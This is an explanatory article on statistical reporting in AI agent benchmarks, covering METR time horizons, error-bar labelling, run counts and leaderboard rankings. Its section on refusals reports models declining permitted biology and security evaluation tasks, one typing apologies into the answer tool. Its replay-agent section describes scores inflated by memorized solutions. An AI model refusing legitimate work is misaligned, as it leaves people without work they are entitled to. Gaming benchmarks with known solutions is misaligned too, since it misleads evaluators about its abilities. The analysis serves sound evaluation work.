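METR published a new task suite and time horizon estimates on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that the best agents, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

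The longer tasks address the most basic criticism of the old suite, which had no task over 30 hours and a warning on every result above 16 hours. METR could not have used that suite to support a claim about a 40-hour week. At the reported pace, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours about seven months later, in mid-2027. That is earlier than the mean forecast from any of Moss's curves, and well before 2030, the date METR got by extending its original long-run trend. The comparison is approximate because the suite changed, and new tasks can shift the estimates even when the agents stay the same.

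The open-ended tasks address another objection, that programs can grade almost every task in the old suite while much real work can't be graded this way. In one new task, agents designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, agents rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon of a working week on software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same horizon for research in general.

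Human times are harder to estimate for longer tasks, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each one is expensive. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published nine days after the update, found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. It could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

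## What critiques of evaluation reporting found

METR labels the 95% intervals on its chart, which is unusual. Most papers that introduce a benchmark report no uncertainty, and many leaderboards show error bars without explaining them.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

*Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), reported that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used statistical tests, a figure that writers on AI evaluation often repeat. The review began with 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one expert answered a set of questions.

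The original finding is that 16.0% of the papers, about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". This is broader than the popular version because a paper with simple error bars could count. The share with a formal test may therefore be lower. The figure also doesn't separate suitable methods from unsuitable ones.

The 16% figure is also uncertain. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two reviewers gave the same answer on about 76% of papers. Still, the true share could be a majority only if the mistakes were very one-sided.

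The review covers only conference papers, not model announcements or company leaderboards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that the figure means many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support a strong claim, not that every reported difference is noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

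Generalized accuracy is based on the assumption that tasks are sampled at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling to choose their tasks, and 7.0% relied on it entirely.

### Error bars without labels

Arawjo's main complaint in the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* is that charts often show one standard error on each side of a score. In large samples, these bars cover the true score about 68% of the time, and 95% intervals are about twice as wide. When two independent scores have bars of equal length that just touch, the p-value for the difference is 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and 0.006 if they show 95% intervals, so readers need to know which kind a chart uses.

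Arawjo found this information missing or hard to find at several organizations. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its margins only a "range", and Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in just two views of an interactive chart. METR was the only organization he came across that used 95% intervals as error bars. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gives unlabelled margins for another benchmark, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 49.6% ± 3.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 45.0% ± 4.1%. In an unpaired comparison, the p-value is 0.42 if these are standard errors and 0.11 if they are 95% margins. The gap is not significant either way, but a slightly larger one could have been significant if the margins were 95% margins and not if they were standard errors.

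Anthropic labels some recent charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label omits the confidence level, but it shows that the bootstrap resamples runs and keeps the tasks fixed, so the bars apply to accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks.

The main results in *STAGE-Claw* come from a single full pass, and other evaluators don't state the number of runs. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with competitors on dozens of benchmarks without error bars, and gives no run counts for the two agent comparisons examined below.

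Each score in OpenAI's tables is also "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, an effect called the winner's curse. If four effort settings were equally good, reporting the highest score would add about 3.3 points to Astra's result on a 66-task benchmark with one run per task, or 1.5 points with five runs per task. These figures use the run variance implied by Astra's margin of error on a public leaderboard. The inflation is smaller if one setting is clearly better.

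### First place by one run

Many leaderboards rank agents whose scores differ by a single success. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, gives 267 results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three for each of the 89 tasks. In October, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 234 successes (87.64%) and GPT-6 Astra second with 233 (87.27%).

Rankings within subject areas are based on even fewer results. In the mathematical sciences part of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, Terminal-Bench ranks Claude Fable 5 first at 33.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at 31.4%. With three runs per task, these percentages are consistent with 17 and 16 successes in 51 runs.

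### What the Terminal-Bench margins cover

On Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the margins are 95% confidence intervals. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard describes the version 4.0 margins only as "reflecting run-to-run variance", but the published numbers are enough to work out what they probably mean.

The benchmark has 66 tasks, and every leaderboard score corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 330, so each agent apparently made five runs per task. The top agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.8% ± 3.1. With the tasks held fixed, the standard error would be largest if all 330 runs had the same chance of success, and even then it would be only 2.6 points, so the reported margin is too wide to be one standard error. It is consistent with a 95% margin for these 66 tasks, which would imply a standard error of 1.6 points.

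For results scored 0 or 1, task variance and run variance add up to p(1 − p), so the margin also reveals the task variance:

σ² = 330 × (0.031/1.96)² = 0.083

τ² = 0.648 × 0.352 − 0.083 = 0.146

SE for tasks like these = √(0.146/66 + 0.083/330) = 0.050

The 95% interval for accuracy on similar tasks is about 55% to 75%, three times as wide as the published interval, which is correct only for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

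### Three claims from September 2026

The same arithmetic can test claims about new models. The first two comparisons in the table come from OpenAI's announcement. The third comes from Anthropic's benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.1, as reported by Vellum, an AI software company.

| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OSWorld 2.0, offline | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% |
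| Lower score | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% | Claude Fable 5, 24.7% |
| Tasks | 66 | At most 108 | Probably 70 |
| Runs per task | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's for Astra, not given for Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's for Astra, official settings for Opus 5 | Anthropic's setup |
| Published error bars | None | None | Standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points |
| Supported for these tasks? | No, unless there were about 25 runs per task | Depends on the runs | Yes |
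| Supported for similar tasks? | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 2.1 points, or about 1.4 tasks. The 55.8% listed for Fable 5.1 matches the score that TechSpot attributes to Anthropic, while three other scores in the same row match the public leaderboard, so the row probably combines results from several evaluators. On the public leaderboard, Astra scored 58.2% ± 2.8 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% ± 3.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, a difference of one run in 330.

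If these figures are 95% margins, the gap has a standard error of 2.4 points, counting only variation between runs on these 66 tasks. With five runs per task, a lead of 2.1 points has a p-value of 0.38. OpenAI would have needed about 25 runs per task for that lead to be significant.

Whether Astra's lead would extend to similar tasks depends on how much it varies from task to task, and measuring that requires unpublished data. With five runs per task, the standard error is 2.4 points if the true lead is the same on every task and 7.1 points if the two agents' success rates are unrelated. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives about 3.7 points. The lead is not significant at any standard error in this range. Even with unlimited runs per task, it would be significant only if the true lead had a standard deviation below 9 points across tasks, which is unlikely for two agents with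 different models and scaffolds.

The OSWorld comparison covers computer-use tasks and gives partial credit. For the 2.4-point lead to be significant on similar tasks, its standard error must be at most 1.2 points. With 108 tasks, this means that the difference between the two agents' scores on each task must have a standard deviation of less than 13 points. Opus 5 fully completed 44.3% of the tasks on the full benchmark. If the same is true of the offline subset, its partial scores must have a standard deviation of at least 27 points. If Astra's scores are equally spread out, the lead is significant only if the two agents' scores have a correlation of about 0.89 or higher across tasks. Wang's rule corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.35.

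For the OSWorld tasks themselves, whether the claim is true depends on how much each agent's score on the same task varies between runs. The claim holds if scores typically vary by less than 9 points with one run per task, or less than 20 points with five. Scores in *Accelerate Bench*, which measures something quite different, varied by 7 to 13 points, so whether the claim holds could depend on the number of runs.

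Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 27.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. The public leaderboard's scores are consistent with 70 tasks run three times each. Even with one run per task and no benefit from pairing, the standard error of the gap over 70 tasks would be 7.9 points, so the lead would be 3.5 standard errors. It would remain significant with as few as 22 tasks. The improvement is therefore real both for these tasks and for similar ones.

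The size of the gap is much less certain. An Anthropic employee wrote that the score had "more than doubled", and Vellum argues that the doubling "survives any reasonable error bar". The ratio of the two scores is 2.1, but with standard errors of about 4 points, its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 3.0. The setup also matters, since Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at only 40.0% on the same benchmark. That is 15.3 points above Anthropic's 24.7% for Fable 5, or about two standard errors in the same cautious calculation.

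### Scaffolds, refusals and broken tasks

Fable 5.1's two scores are 12.6 points apart and come from different setups, so no interval accounts for the difference. More runs would only measure each setup's score more precisely.

Changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking. The table shows two models on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, each first in its own developer's scaffold and then in Terminus 2, which both used.

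| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

The first column is more useful to someone choosing a complete product, and the second comes closer to isolating the language model. Evaluators can also rank models differently on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI scored GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 (87.27% to 85.02%), while Artificial Analysis, another testing company, scored Fable 5.1 higher (91.4% to 89.9%).

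Refusals make it harder to define which agent is being evaluated. Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to biology or computer security, so Vals AI let older Claude models take over after a refusal. Counting those runs as failures lowers its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, where older models helped with 74% of the tasks, the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%. Both ways of scoring are legitimate, but only the lower scores measure Fable 5.1 on its own.

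Some refusals go unnoticed until someone reads the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute analyzed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 security tasks ten times. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. Its success rate was therefore a poor measure of its ability, and more runs would not have fixed the problem.

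Broken tasks have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. Repairs don't help all agents equally. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%. On version 4.0, which had longer time limits, eight fewer tasks and many repaired ones, Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3%. The first lead was too small to distinguish from noise, but the second is about 2.6 standard errors, treating the set of tasks as fixed. An agent that ran out of time on a task in version 3.0 might have been able to complete it with a longer limit.

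Contamination means that a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. Similarly, an agent may find a published answer during the evaluation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, two remembered solutions can add 3 points to a score, which is more than Astra's claimed lead over Fable 5.1.

### The replay agent

D'Oro and colleagues built an extreme example of memorization. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a successful run by a frontier model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated them without reading the screen.

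| Benchmark | Frontier model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script works on OSWorld and MobileWorld because every run of a task starts from the same state, so the same clicks usually have the same effect. On DigiWorld, where the starting state varies, the recorded clicks land in the wrong places.

On a fully predictable benchmark, the script can repeat any success from the original agent's k recorded runs, so its expected score equals that agent's pass@k. In the invented example, a script built from agent B's 50 runs would score 70% on every pass, compared with 46% for B.

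Ten runs of such a script would give almost identical results, so an interval based on run variance would be extremely narrow, although the script cannot do any task that differs even slightly from the recording. Resampling tasks would widen the interval but leave it centred on the same inflated score.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the frontier model had to find those sequences in the first place, and the script's success doesn't prove that any model has memorized them. But a high score on a static benchmark can't distinguish a capable agent from one that has seen the solutions, whereas a test with altered starting states can.

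### What the guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalizing results beyond a benchmark's intended scope (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

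Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that evaluators publish the variance of each task's results across runs and not present a single run as evidence of reliable capability. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. They want repeated runs not only for precision but also because an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails a different 30% each time, and evaluators can't tell the two apart from a single run.

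The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, represents ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It recommends:

- several runs per task, with the number balanced against the budget and documented
- a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of tasks
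- standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with the results
- a record of the model version, provider, code version, settings and full logs
- separate tasks for tuning prompts and for the final score

The last recommendation guards against the winner's curse. But the document formally excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It therefore doesn't settle when one agent's lead over another is large enough to report.

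All of this is little extra work for a developer that has already run the evaluation. Readers could have assessed the Terminal-Bench claim much more easily if OpenAI had reported the number of runs, the scaffold used for each score and the results by task.

### Are repeated runs too expensive?

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost of testing on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, at $20,700 for Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A university group may not be able to pay for five runs of either test, but it would hardly need them to compare these two models, because they scored 30.2% and 7.8%.

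Close comparisons need more data. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, fully evaluating GPT-6 Astra cost $3,300 and fully evaluating Claude Fable 5.1 cost $6,200. If those totals cover all five runs per task, running both agents once per task would cost about $1,900 instead of $9,500. By Wang's rule, the standard error of their gap on similar tasks would then be 6.1 points instead of 3.7. Even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points, so after the first few runs the money is better spent on new tasks. Detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power would take roughly 1,800 tasks with five runs each.

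Cost is a good reason not to demand many repetitions of every evaluation, but it doesn't justify ranking two agents by a difference the evaluation was too small to detect. An evaluator who can afford only one pass can still publish each task's result, so that readers can use McNemar's test to assess whether one agent is better on similar tasks. Repeating a small random sample of tasks gives a rough estimate of the variance between runs at modest cost.

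### Questions to ask about a claimed difference

1. Does the claim concern these particular tasks or similar tasks in general?
2. How many tasks were there, how many runs did each agent make per task, and on how many tasks did the agents' results differ?
3. Do the error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval, and do they include task variance?
4. Did both agents have the same version of the tasks, the same time limits and the same grader, and which scaffold and effort setting did each use?
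5. How many models, prompts or settings did the evaluator try before choosing the reported score?
6. Could the agents have seen the solutions, and do they still succeed when details of the tasks change?
7. Has anyone read the transcripts to look for refusals, broken tasks and cheating?
8. Would one more success or failure change the ranking?
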